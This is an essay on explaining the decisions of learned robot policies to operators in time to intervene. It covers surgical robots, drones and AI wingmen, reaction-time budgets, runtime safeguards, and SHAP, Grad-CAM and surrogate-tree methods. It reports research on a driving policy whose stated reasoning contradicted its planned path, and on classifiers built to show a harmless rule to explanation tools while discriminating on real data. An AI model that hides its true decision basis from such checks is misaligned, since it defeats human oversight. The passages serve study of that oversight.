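*Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) puts pilots and operators of advanced military systems in a separate group, who want more depth than ordinary users because of their technical skill. This seems right for training and briefings. In flight, though, a pilot's expertise is in flying rather than neural networks, and it doesn't give them more time to read.

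### Information that resembles an explanation

Researchers use this field's terms inconsistently. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman complain that researchers disagree even on what "transparency", "interpretability", "explainability" and "understandability" mean. The differences are easier to see in an example, such as a search drone that descends when its camera detects mist.

| Kind of information | What a person might see |
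|---|---|
| Interpretable model | The rule "if the camera detects mist, descend to 20 metres" |
| Status | "Descending to 20 metres" |
| Confidence figure | "Mist: 60%" |
| Alarm | A flashing border around the drone's icon |
| Log | A file of timed sensor readings and commands |
| Explanation | "Descending because mist is hiding the ground" |

A model is interpretable if a person can read directly how it works. Such a model makes explanations easy to produce, but does not provide them by itself. A program with 5,000 readable rules would be interpretable, yet no operator could find the rule responsible for a drone's sudden turn while the drone was still turning. Similarly, a log may contain everything needed to explain an accident, but somebody has to analyse it first.

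Status is harder to separate from explanation. The National Academies separate them partly by timing, with "display transparency" giving a real-time view of what the system is doing and explanations looking back at the reasons. EASA allows an explanation to come before the action, which works better for operators. "About to descend because of mist" and "descended because of mist" are both explanations because they give a reason, but only the first arrives in time for the operator to prevent the descent.

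### What an explanation can contain

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang designed their drone display to show an event (the drone has detected mist), an action (it is flying lower and slower) and a reason (to see better). EASA's list of possible content is longer and includes the system's goal, its data sources, the assumptions behind its training and any trade-off it is making, such as between risk and cost. Much of that is better suited to a briefing. During the task, an operator could use five kinds of content, which the table illustrates for the gallbladder operation. The last column refers to a model of transparency explained below.

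| Content | Example | Level in Chen's model |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot has detected | "Cystic duct here, artery behind it" | 1 |
| What it will do next | "Placing a second clip, then cutting" | 1 |
| Why this action and not another | "A lower clip could pinch the main bile duct" | 2 |
| How uncertain the outcome is | "90% chance that the clip will hold" | 3 |
| What would change the action | "Will stop if another tube comes into view" | Not listed |

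These kinds of content matter because they support the operator's situation awareness, or grasp of what is going on around them. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley divided it into three levels, in a definition that the National Academies also use: perceiving the relevant things in the environment, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them in the near future. A surgeon might perceive a clip moving towards a tube, comprehend that the tube is the main bile duct, and project that the clip will block it.

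*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, adapts Endsley's levels to describe what a machine should show its operator. At level 1, the display shows the machine's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 adds its reasoning and the constraints it considered, and level 3 adds predicted outcomes, including the chance of failure and how uncertain the predictions are. The researchers do not expect more transparency always to raise trust, because an operator who sees that the machine is unreliable ought to trust it less.

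Neither set of levels has an obvious place for information about what would change the system's action. *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) puts it at its own third level, together with what the system will do next. This information could be especially useful to a supervisor. If the robot is supposed to stop when another tube comes into view but keeps moving when one does, the surgeon knows that something is wrong.

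Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues treat theirs as separate kinds of information. They write that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, levels 1 and 3. If they are right, an operator can sometimes intervene well without knowing the system's reasons. For example, a surgeon who sees that the planned cut crosses the main bile duct knows enough to stop the robot.

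Reasons are valuable when an action looks strange but might be correct, or looks fine but depends on a mistaken premise. A later paper on the same model, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), gives an example of the second case. A planning program shows that it considered three constraints, and the operator knows from an intelligence report that one of them is unimportant. The operator tells the program to ignore that constraint and gets a better plan. If the program had shown only the plan, the operator might never have noticed the mistake.

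Some experimental evidence supports showing reasons. In a study by Mercado and colleagues that the National Academies describe, adding a planning program's reasoning to its recommendations increased rejection of bad advice by 12% and acceptance of good advice by 11%. Chen and colleagues thought levels 1 and 3 might be enough when time is short, but the Mercado study added the levels in order, so it never tested those two without level 2.

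### Faithfulness and plausibility

All of this assumes that the explanation is true of the system. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what determined the system's output, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either without the other. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge relies on one to assess whether a defendant will reoffend. It would be equally bad in an operating theatre, where it could persuade a surgeon not to stop the robot.

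In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) tested driving policies that write out their reasoning before planning a path. They used an image generator to add hazards to photographs of roads. In one picture with an added cyclist, a policy wrote that it should slow down, then planned a path on which the car sped up. The text is sensible and mentions the right hazard, so it would reassure a supervisor just when they should intervene.

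A supervisor could at least catch that error by watching the car's speed. An error is harder to catch when the words and the action agree. A policy might output "stopping for the red light" and stop, when it was responding to the brake lights of the car in front. Nobody would notice until the car came to a red light with no car in front of it. Foutter and colleagues point out that consistency between words and actions is necessary for faithfulness but does not prove it.

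A faithful explanation can also be wrong about the world. In one scenario that Agrawal and Cleland-Huang staged, a drone mistook a ball for a person and began to track it. The message "person detected, tracking" would faithfully explain why the drone changed course. It would also help an operator catch the mistake, because they could look at the video and see a ball.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful, but operators still have reason to want a faithful one. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary text classifier that highlights the words that supposedly determined its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the silly-looking highlights would warn them of errors, even though every highlight is false. For a robot's operator, such a warning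 works only as long as the pattern seen in testing continues, and a rare situation may well break it. A faithful explanation is more likely to remain informative in that situation, because it reflects what is driving the robot's action at the time.

Perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular use. Two studies of robot arms suggest that the answer can vary even within one policy. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) corrected a policy's false statement that the arm was already holding a packet of cream cheese, and the policy's planned movements hardly changed. But *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), which studied the same policy according to Karnik and colleagues, found that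 changing the objects named in the text did change the robot's actions. On this evidence, an operator could put some trust in the text about which object the arm is reaching for, but not in the text about whether the arm is holding it. There is no settled way to measure faithfulness, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different methods can reach different conclusions.

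### Four borderline cases

In laparoscopic (keyhole) surgery, the surgeon works from a camera image, and software can overlay a heat map that colours the parts that most influenced the policy. DAIS's *Real-Time Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, from a British and American defence research programme, describes a method that highlights live video in this way. A heat map is a partial explanation because it shows which parts of the image mattered, but not how the policy interpreted them. A bright patch on the cystic duct could mean that the policy recommends clipping the duct or avoiding it. The map is therefore better at raising doubts than at settling them. The surgeon has a good reason to pause if the brightest patch is a reflection on a metal instrument, but a bright patch on the duct doesn't show that the policy identified the duct correctly.

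The drone message "turning left, mast ahead" is an explanation, and a good one for its length. It gives the action and the cause, and the operator can check the cause against the video in a second or so. If there is no mast, the operator can cancel the turn. The message does not explain why the drone is turning left rather than right, which would matter if there were a power line on the left. Whether the message faithfully reports the cause of the turn depends on the drone's design. If the drone has a separate planner, the software can read the mast from the same map that determined the turn. If it flies on a single policy and a second network writes the captions, the caption may be only a plausible guess.

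A wingman that shows its planned route without reasons gives the pilot status information at Chen's level 1, with some projection, since the pilot can see where the aircraft will be. The route explains nothing, but it partly meets EASA's test of relevance, because a pilot who knows that friendly aircraft are about to cross it can order a change. It helps the pilot less when it contains an unexpected detour, which might be a software fault or a response to a radar that the wingman has detected and the fighter has not. Adding "avoiding radar" to the map would let the pilot check the claim against other sensors, or at least ask for the radar's position.

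An amber light that shows the robot's confidence is low is not an explanation, because it doesn't show what the robot is uncertain about. The National Academies, drawing on work by Endsley and Jones, separate uncertainty about the data, about what the data mean, about what will happen next, and about whether the chosen action will succeed. In surgery, these call for different responses. A surgeon might clean a smoky lens, identify a doubtful duct themselves, ease the tension on tissue that could tear, or choose another place to cut. With only the amber light, the surgeon can slow or pause the robot and then look for the cause. If the display added "lens obscured", the surgeon would know to clean the lens.

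## How much time there is to explain

In engineering, a real-time computation is one that finishes before a deadline, whether or not it is fast. An explanation that takes two minutes to produce is in time if the wingman is four minutes from the enemy radar, but even a tenth of a second is too long if the drone will hit a branch before then. The operator's deadline is the last moment at which an intervention can still prevent harm, and the time budget runs from the first sign of the hazard to that moment.

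That last moment comes before the harm, because interventions take time to work. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, call it the "Last Time To Decide" and calculate it by subtracting an action's lead time from the deadline. One of their examples is an overloaded power line, which heats up and expands until automatic equipment disconnects it. If the disconnection is ten minutes away and rerouting the power takes four (made-up figures), operators have six minutes to decide.

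### The time-budget condition

An operator can use an explanation to prevent harm only if five steps fit into the budget:

detecting + generating + reading + deciding + acting < time budget

Detecting means noticing that something may be wrong, and generating means computing the explanation. Acting covers only the operator's movement, such as pressing a stop button. The robot's braking or withdrawal is not in the sum because the budget already excludes it. The sum slightly overestimates the time needed because steps can overlap, as when a surgeon reaches for the stop button while still reading.

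An explanation adds two steps, generating and reading, to the three the operator already has to fit in, so it is worth the time only if it makes the decision quicker or better. The time needed to generate it depends on the method and the hardware, but the time for the other steps depends mostly on people.

### How long people take

The best measurements come from automated driving, where researchers time how long drivers take to resume control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments, almost all in simulators, with a total of 4,556 participants. Take-over time ran from the car's request to take over, or the appearance of a hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The experiments produced 520 average times for different conditions.

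| Condition | Mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| All conditions | 2.72 s |
| High urgency | 2.25 s |
| Medium urgency | 3.03 s |
| Low urgency | 3.95 s |
| No handheld device | 2.54 s |
| Handheld device | 3.61 s |

Drivers take longer to respond when they have more time. In experiments that compared a large time budget with a small one, they took 1.35 seconds longer with the large one. The overall mean therefore partly reflects how long drivers chose to take, and isn't the fastest they can respond. Average times ranged from 0.69 seconds to 19.8 seconds, with the slowest coming from drivers who had a 60-second countdown.

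Practice and the type of warning also affect takeover time. Within an experiment, drivers took over one second faster the second time than the first. They took over 1.41 seconds faster when warnings included sound or vibration than when they were purely visual, although this figure rests on five or fewer studies. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that head-up displays, which project information into the driver's line of sight, cut takeover time by about 15%.

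These figures are averages, and a designer has to allow for the slowest drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the means suggest, and that collisions come from the outliers. In a study by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers in no particular hurry took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Claims Journal's *Secondary Tasks Delay Takeover Time in Automated Vehicles* (2017). Allowing only the average time would therefore give a large share of drivers too little. Zhang and colleagues describe one earlier review that concluded less than 7 seconds was insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and another that concluded 10 seconds was adequate.

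Takeover time also doesn't measure how well the driver then drives, since someone can grab the wheel in a second without understanding what is happening. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) reports that drivers with better situation awareness had faster first reactions, such as looking back at the road, but that awareness added little to predictions of takeover time. If the same is true of other operators, explanations that improve their awareness may help them intervene better, but not much faster.

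An explanation adds reading time, which most of these experiments did not measure separately. In *Timing Matters*, Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues had 17 people play a game in which a brief cue showed them which colour of coin to collect. The players took 2.58 seconds on average to act on the cue, close to the 3 seconds the researchers' model of attention had predicted. That time covers reading, deciding and acting, but the cue was a very simple instruction. A reason that someone has to weigh up would probably take longer.

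### From drivers to surgeons and pilots

There seems to be no comparable body of measurements for surgeons or pilots supervising learned policies. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) describes time as the most crucial factor in a hand-over but notes that surgical researchers rarely assess hand-overs. In *Situation Awareness at Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (2020), seven people did take over control at a da Vinci surgical console, but they were driving a simulated car.

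Surgeons and pilots train for years, and a surgeon who is already watching the instruments should react faster than a driver looking at a phone. But their response may also be more complicated. A driver usually has to brake or steer, whereas a surgeon may have to choose between releasing the tissue, holding it still and withdrawing, and a pilot directing several wingmen first has to find the right one. The time needed also depends on the environment. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* cites studies that suggest taking control of a ship requires around 20 seconds or more, even with somebody already in the control room.

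Experienced operators may intervene later than novices. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to watch a simulated robot explore four tunnels. They were asked to help it once in each tunnel, by setting a new waypoint, if they thought it was in difficulty. Everyone saw the same recorded movements until they intervened. Novices intervened significantly earlier than the others. People who knew such robots gave it more time to recover, which is sensible when a robot is stuck in a tunnel but could be dangerous when it is holding a blade. Only five participants counted as experienced, so the result is tentative.

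The driving figures are probably a fair guide to order of magnitude, but they are not precise enough to certify a surgical robot. An alert operator who only has to press stop may need one to three seconds, and one who has to understand the situation and take over the task may need ten or more.

### A robot about to cut

The rabbit operations by Yee and colleagues show how quickly a learned policy can reach an irreversible step. In each animal, the surgeon placed the two instruments and compared their starting state with the range in the training demonstrations. All six measurements were within range for the first rabbit but only four for the second and third, and the surgeon handed over control anyway. The policy then reached for the appendix and cut it without the surgeon touching the instruments, working for 34.2, 16.8 and 14.7 seconds in the three rabbits. It ran at five steps a second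 and fired the cautery, which cuts tissue with electrical heat, for 4.6, 3.0 and 3.2 seconds.

In the fourth rabbit, the surgeon handed over the robot's left arm with its joints in an awkward configuration. An automatic governor that keeps the arm's joints within their limits stopped the run before the policy could act, and the surgeon removed the appendix by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation.

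A three-second cut at this rate is 15 steps, so nobody could read a reason for each. Yee and colleagues did not measure whether a surgeon could at least stop a bad cut in time, so the following figures are illustrative. Suppose the jaws close on the wrong tissue one second before the current starts, and half a second of current does lasting damage. The surgeon would have 1.5 seconds to stop the cut, less than the 2.25 seconds that drivers averaged in urgent takeovers. A very alert surgeon might see the wrong tissue and hit stop, but would not have time to read why the policy chose it.

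The surgeon would probably have more time if the explanation came before the cutting phase. The surgeon had to press a key for the policy to start that phase, so software could mark the intended cut on the screen and wait for the key. The surgeon would then have as long as the robot can safely hold the appendix, which is probably at least long enough to read a sentence and look at the tissue.

### A drone approaching an obstacle

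Suppose that a drone flies at speed v, that its camera first shows an obstacle at distance d, and that it brakes at a constant rate a. Braking takes a distance of v²/2a. The drone covers the rest of the distance at full speed while everything else happens, so:

time budget = (d − v²/2a) / v = d/v − v/2a

With an illustrative speed of 10 metres a second, an available distance of 40 metres and a deceleration of 5 m/s², braking takes 10 metres. That leaves 30 metres, or 3 seconds, before braking must start. If the operator needs the 2.58 seconds that Bairy and colleagues measured, only 0.42 seconds remain for detecting the problem, generating the message and sending signals both ways over the radio link. That may be just enough with an average operator, but probably not with a slow one.

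Speed affects the budget more than one might expect, because a faster drone both arrives sooner and needs more room to stop.

| Speed | Braking distance | Time budget at 40 m |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 7.5 s |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 3 s |
| 15 m/s | 22.5 m | 1.2 s |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 0 s |

Better sensors help as well. At 10 metres a second, each extra 10 metres of range adds a second.

The calculation assumes that the explanation exposes the mistake. If the network fails to detect a power line, no message will mention the line, and the operator has to notice the omission within the same three seconds.

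### A wingman's route and its close manoeuvres

The time available to explain a decision can vary greatly within one machine. DARPA gives no timings for its AI-flown F-16s, so these figures are illustrative too. Suppose a wingman flying at 250 metres a second plans a detour around a radar 60 kilometres, or four minutes, ahead. If turning onto a different route takes 30 seconds, the pilot has three and a half minutes, which is enough to finish another task, read the reason for the detour and question it.

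Now suppose the same wingman is 50 metres from the fighter and begins to close at 50 metres a second, so they will collide in one second. If the wingman needs 0.7 seconds to change course, the pilot has 0.3 seconds to respond, less than half the fastest average in Zhang and colleagues' review. Even with no explanation to read, the pilot could not command the wingman in time to prevent the collision.

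Much of a wingman's work lies between these extremes. An earlier DARPA aircraft, the X-62A, flew dogfights under AI control, but the F-16 programme concentrates on combat beyond visual range with several aircraft. Decisions in such combat, such as which target to follow or when to turn back, may well allow tens of seconds, so explanations during the mission are more likely to be feasible than in a dogfight.

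### Before, during and after an action

An explanation before an action gives the operator a chance to veto it. An explanation during the action can still help the operator stop the rest of it, which is useful if a robot is holding tissue taut for five minutes but not if it is closing a clip in half a second. An explanation after the action can only help the operator limit the damage or prevent a repeat.

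Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) compared these timings in *Look Who's Talking Now*. Thirty-two people each took four drives in a simulated self-driving car, which reacted to three unexpected events on each drive, such as an oversized vehicle blocking the road. On one drive, the car gave no explanations. On another, it gave a short spoken explanation seven seconds before acting ("Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."), and on a third, it gave one within a second after acting. On the fourth, it explained what it intended to do and then asked for permission.

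Du and colleagues found that participants' trust ratings were significantly higher when the explanation came before the action than when it came late, when there was none, or when the system asked for permission. Trust in the two drives with unprompted explanations, taken together, was no higher than in the drive without any, so the benefit depended on timing. They found no significant differences in anxiety or mental workload.

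The experiment is weak evidence about supervision, however, because the car always behaved reasonably and participants were told never to take over. Higher trust was appropriate in that car, but it could have delayed an intervention in a car that was about to make a mistake. According to the published list of events, each timing was also tested with different events, which could account for some of the difference. Seven seconds' notice is also more than twice the total time available in the drone example above.

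Earlier driving studies that Du and colleagues review fit the pattern fairly well. Three studies that explained the car's action beforehand found benefits, while Körber and colleagues, who explained a takeover request afterwards, found better understanding but no significant gain in trust. One of the three, by Koo and colleagues in 2015, measured driving as well as attitudes. People drove most safely when the car told them both what it was about to do and why, and least safely when it told them only what it was about to do. This is some of the better evidence that reasons can be worth the time they take to read. However, *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) notes that the same information also risks overloading the driver.

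Later results are less clear. In *Explaining Before or After Acting?* (2021), a social robot explained an undesirable behaviour before or after doing it, and explaining beforehand did not have the predicted effect. *When to Explain?* (2024), a study of 303 people using AI systems rather than robots, found that explanations beforehand seemed most valuable when the AI was biased, and explanations afterwards when it was not. Since an operator doesn't know in advance when the robot will be wrong, this is a modest argument for explaining early. Both studies measured people's perceptions. *When2Talk* (2026), a review of research on talking cars, lists perceived risk, driving difficulty and correctness among the other factors that affect how people judge an explanation.

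People tend to want explanations in risky and near-crash situations rather than all the time, according to the 2024 overview, but those situations leave the least time to read them. A system that explains itself only once there is danger may satisfy users in surveys but still be too late to help them.

### When nobody could react in time

If the time budget is shorter than a human reaction, an explanation cannot help the operator prevent the harm, and many of the worst accidents happen that fast. Faster software does not solve this, because even an instant explanation would leave the pilot 0.3 seconds. Designers can give the explanation earlier, lengthen the time budget, or stop relying on the person for the first response.

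**Explaining the plan beforehand.** A pilot might learn in the briefing that a wingman will break right if another aircraft comes within 200 metres. When it does, the pilot doesn't need to read an explanation, and if it breaks left, the pilot knows at once that something is wrong. There is a little evidence that people respond faster to events they expect. Zhang and colleagues found that, in the few experiments that tested this, drivers who could anticipate a takeover request responded about half a second faster.

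Briefing operators in advance takes training time, they have to remember what they were told, and the plan may be out of date by the time they need it. More fundamentally, a briefing covers only the situations somebody thought of, so it helps least with rare failures. It may still help an operator recognise that the robot has left the plan, even if it doesn't explain why.

**Slowing down or pausing.** The drone in the example would have to slow from 10 to about 5.3 metres a second to give its operator 7 seconds instead of 3. A search would then take nearly twice as long, which is a serious drawback if someone is lying in the snow. A wingman cannot stop, but it can keep further away from the fighter. At 500 metres, the same closing speed would leave more than nine seconds, but the aircraft would lose the benefits of close formation.

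Surgical robots can pause more easily. Ten pauses of 15 seconds would add two and a half minutes to an operation, which seems tolerable if they come before irreversible steps. But pauses also take up the surgeon's attention. In the tissue experiment by Thompson and colleagues, the position alarm made a person take over in 23 of 40 trials. Frequent requests can also lead people to approve them out of habit. In Du and colleagues' study, people rated the car that asked permission as less intelligent than the one that explained before acting.

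Runtime assurance lets an automatic safeguard act before the operator gets an explanation. A monitor hands control to a simpler, well-tested controller when the system nears a safety limit.

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System is one such safeguard, although it usually protects against a human pilot's mistake. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the software pulls it up. The pilot doesn't need to act but can override it, according to Defence Blog. Tests that ended in 2010 included 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, Air Combat Command reports. If the pull-ups were independent, the failure rate in those conditions was probably below 0.2%, by the rule of three. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the system has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

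Two of the pilots had passed out from the forces of a turn, according to Popular Science. In one case the system engaged at about 2,600 feet. An unconscious pilot could not have used an explanation or supervised the system, so the safeguard had to act on its own. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that the Air Force laboratory has also developed an equivalent system for mid-air collisions. That system is closer to what the wingman in the example would need.

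This works because software can calculate when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, and because pulling up is almost always the right response. Surgery often lacks both conditions. Stopping halfway through a cut may leave a vessel bleeding, and letting go may make the bleeding worse.

Yee and colleagues' robot would abort if an instrument's shaft strayed more than 5 millimetres from the point where it entered the body. The shaft never strayed more than 0.84 millimetres under the policy's control, and every breach of the limit that day happened while a person was operating the robot remotely. The cautery also had five conditions for firing, including closed jaws, two requests in a row and an interlock for the operator. These checks are useful, but only the operator's interlock could prevent a neat, well-controlled cut through the wrong tissue. A safeguard against such a cut would have to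 recognise the tissue, which is the kind of judgement the policy may get wrong.

So automatic safeguards suit fast hazards that engineers can define with measurements, such as height or joint angle. Cases where a system misidentifies something are harder to define this way, and a person with a few seconds and a good explanation may still handle them better.

A safeguard that acts first also creates a new need for explanation. A pilot whose jet suddenly climbs has to decide whether to let it continue, and could override a correct manoeuvre that looks like a fault. One word on the display, such as "terrain", might be enough at that moment. A fuller explanation can wait until the aircraft is safely above the ground, when the pilot has to decide whether to resume the original course.

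## Computing an explanation while the robot acts

Showing the word "terrain" takes almost no computing, because the system that pulled the jet up had already compared the jet's height with the ground's. A neural network doesn't produce a ready-made explanation like this, so other software has to convert its calculations into something an operator can use before the time budget runs out.

Engineers can add a method that explains a finished policy, or they can build the policy so that part of its working is readable from the start. Kong and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey. Adding an explanation method is easier because a working policy doesn't have to be retrained. But the explanation is then a separate calculation, which can be wrong even when the policy is right.

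### Heat maps from gradients

A gradient measures how much an output would change if some value inside the network changed slightly. Training relies on gradients to adjust the weights, so standard software computes them quickly, and heat maps reuse that software. One of the best-known methods is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017. For a surgical policy it would work like this:

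1. The policy processes the camera image as usual. Partway through, its vision layers have turned the image into a stack of several hundred coarse grids, each responding to some visual pattern. For an image of 320 by 192 pixels, each grid might have 10 by 6 cells.
2. The software picks one of the policy's outputs, such as the command to close the jaws.
3. It works backwards through the network (a backward pass) to find how much that output would rise if the value in each cell rose slightly.
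4. It averages these gradients over each grid, which gives the grid a weight.
5. It multiplies every grid by its weight, adds the grids together, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the image as colours.

A full backward pass takes roughly twice as long as running the network forwards, and Grad-CAM only has to go back as far as the grids. If the policy takes 5 milliseconds per image, the map adds about 10 milliseconds at most, so heat maps are fast enough to compute while the robot acts. The DAIS programme's version, Selective Relevance, runs on an edge processor, a small computer near the sensor. It separates the parts of a video that matter because they are moving from those that matter because of how they look. In footage of an explosion, it marked the origin of the blast and part of the debris cloud's leading edge as relevant motion. DAIS rated the technology at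 readiness level 3 to 4, meaning laboratory work.

The surgeon sees the map as patches of colour over the tissue. It doesn't show how the policy interpreted those areas, and it may be too coarse to separate two adjacent ducts, since each cell in the example covers 32 by 32 pixels. Each map also covers only one output, so a policy that controls two arms with seven numbers each has 14 possible maps for every step, and somebody has to choose which one to display.

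Gradients can also cause a less obvious fault. Suppose a policy closes the jaws whenever it detects at least one of two landmarks, and both are in view. Slightly fading one landmark doesn't change the action, because the other is enough. Both gradients are then close to zero, so the map can leave both landmarks dark even though they are the only reason for the action.

### Shapley values

Shapley-value attribution handles the two landmarks better because it removes parts of the input completely instead of changing them slightly. Lloyd Shapley developed the method in game theory in 1953 to divide a team's winnings according to what each member contributes. Lundberg and Lee adapted it to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. In SHAP, the team members are the features of the input, such as patches of an image, and the winnings are the policy's output.

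For a policy with n features, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The policy outputs v(S) when it receives only the features in S, so the second bracket is the change in output when feature i is added. The first bracket weights these changes so that every order of adding the features counts equally.

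Suppose a drone brakes at 7 m/s² on an image that contains a branch and the branch's shadow. With both hidden, it doesn't brake. With only the branch visible it brakes at 4 m/s², and with only the shadow visible at 1 m/s². The branch adds 4 if it is revealed first and 6 if it is revealed after the shadow, so its contribution is the average, 5. The shadow adds 1 or 3, so its contribution is 2. The contributions add up to the full 7, and an operator could see from them that the drone is braking mainly for the branch. With the two landmarks, each would get half the credit.

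Exact computation becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Each feature is either present or hidden, so the policy has to run on all 2ⁿ combinations of n features.

| Features | Combinations | Time at 5 ms per run |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 1.3 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 87 minutes |
| 60 | about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | about 180 million years |

Cutting a 320 by 192 pixel image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels gives sixty features, so this is not an extreme case. In practice, the software tries a random sample of combinations and estimates the contributions from those. Running 2,000 combinations one after another, at 5 milliseconds each, takes 10 seconds. In that time, a drone moving at 10 metres a second would fly 100 metres, and the fastest of the rabbit operations would be two-thirds complete.

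A graphics processor can shorten this by running many combinations at once. If it handles 100 images together in 50 milliseconds, the 2,000 runs take one second. But the sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as long.

Researchers in Norway ran into this difficulty when explaining a policy that docks a boat. In *Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking*, they tried Kernel SHAP, a sampling method of this kind, and LIME, which fits a new simple model around each decision. A related paper, *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, warns that such methods can require too much computation for robots that need explanations in real time.

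Hiding features can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. If grey squares cover half the tissue in an endoscope image, v(S) partly measures how the policy reacts to grey squares. In 2020, Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness by building classifiers that made discriminatory decisions on real data but applied a harmless rule to the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create. The explanations then often pointed to the harmless rule.

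FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues presented in 2022, does the slow computation before the task starts. Engineers train a second network, the explainer, to output all the contributions at once. During training, the software hides a random selection of patches, runs the original model on the rest, and adjusts the explainer so that its contributions for the visible patches add up to the change in the model's output. After many adjustments, the explainer approximates the Shapley values, though the software never computes them exactly. An explanation then takes one pass through the explainer, perhaps 5 milliseconds instead of 10 seconds.

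The operator would see the same kind of picture as before, with a number or a colour for each patch. But a neural network now produces the explanation, and its errors are as hard to anticipate as the policy's. Engineers also have to retrain the explainer whenever the policy changes, which would happen often for a wingman.

### Simpler stand-in models

Another way to save time is to imitate the whole policy with a model that people can read. *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022) describes doing this for a policy that docks a vessel in a simulation of Trondheim harbour. The policy is a network with two hidden layers of 400 units each. It receives eight numbers, including the vessel's speed, its heading and its distance from the nearest obstacle, and sets the force of three thrusters and the angle of two of them.

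The stand-in is a linear model tree. It starts with yes-or-no questions about single inputs, such as whether the obstacle is closer than 20 metres. The answers lead to one of 312 endpoints, or leaves, and each leaf contains simple formulas that approximate the network's output in that kind of situation. In a made-up leaf, the formula for one thruster might be

force = 2 × distance to berth − 10 × speed

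With 30 metres to go and a speed of 4 metres a second, distance contributes +60 and speed −40, for a force of 20, and these contributions are the explanation. Finding the leaf and doing the sums takes very little computation, so the tree can run alongside the network. Gjærum and colleagues designed one display for developers and another for the seafarer, who has less time and more at stake.

The same tree can answer "what if" questions. In *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (2022), the researchers used it to find counterfactuals, which are statements of the form "if the state had been different in this way, the action would have been different in that way". The method has four steps:

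1. Find the leaf for the current state and rank the other leaves by how near they are in the tree.
2. In each nearby leaf, search for a state that changes the action a lot while changing the inputs little, and preferably only a few of them.
3. Feed that state to the original network and record what it does.
4. Report the difference between the two states and between the two actions.

On a laptop processor, this took an average of 0.036 seconds over 250 states for the docking vessel. It took 0.21 seconds for a simpler test, in which a network balances an upright pendulum. The pendulum took longer even though its tree was smaller, with 220 leaves, which is odd because the researchers name ranking the leaves as the slowest step. Both times are short compared with the time someone needs to read the result.

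Checking the answer with the original network is the best part of this design. The tree only guides the search, and the reported action is what the network would have done in that state. The search can still miss a smaller change that would have made as much difference.

The suggested state can also be physically impossible. The free end of a pendulum moves in a circle, so its horizontal and vertical positions have to change together, but the preference for changing few inputs favours changing only one of them. Gjærum and colleagues suggest describing the pendulum by its angle instead, or adding the circle to the search as a constraint. These fixes work when engineers know the equation, but nobody has an equation that defines which endoscope images are possible.

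Few other methods let robots answer questions like these. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) lists nine examples of robots that explain themselves and places only three, including the docking work, at the level of counterfactuals. Most of the others describe a plan that the robot already stores in readable form.

A tree works well for the docking policy because the policy has eight inputs, each meaningful to a sailor. The method could also explain a drone's learned planner that works from distances and speeds, and a wingman's tactical software may have similar inputs. It could not explain a policy that goes straight from images to movements, because a tree that branched on single pixels would be useless to a reader.

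### Policies built to be read

A concept bottleneck is a layer in the middle of a policy network that people can read. The part of the network before it turns the image into scores for concepts that people have named, and the part after it chooses the action from those scores alone. Koh and colleagues proposed the modern form of the design in 2020.

Before placing clips during a gallbladder removal, surgeons check, among other things, that exactly two tubes enter the gallbladder and that the tissue around them has been cleared away. A bottleneck policy might output 0.95 for "two tubes visible" and 0.30 for "tissue cleared", and therefore not clip. The surgeon could compare both scores with the video. If the tissue was clear, the surgeon could correct the score, and the policy's action would change. The explanation takes no extra time because the policy has to compute the scores anyway.

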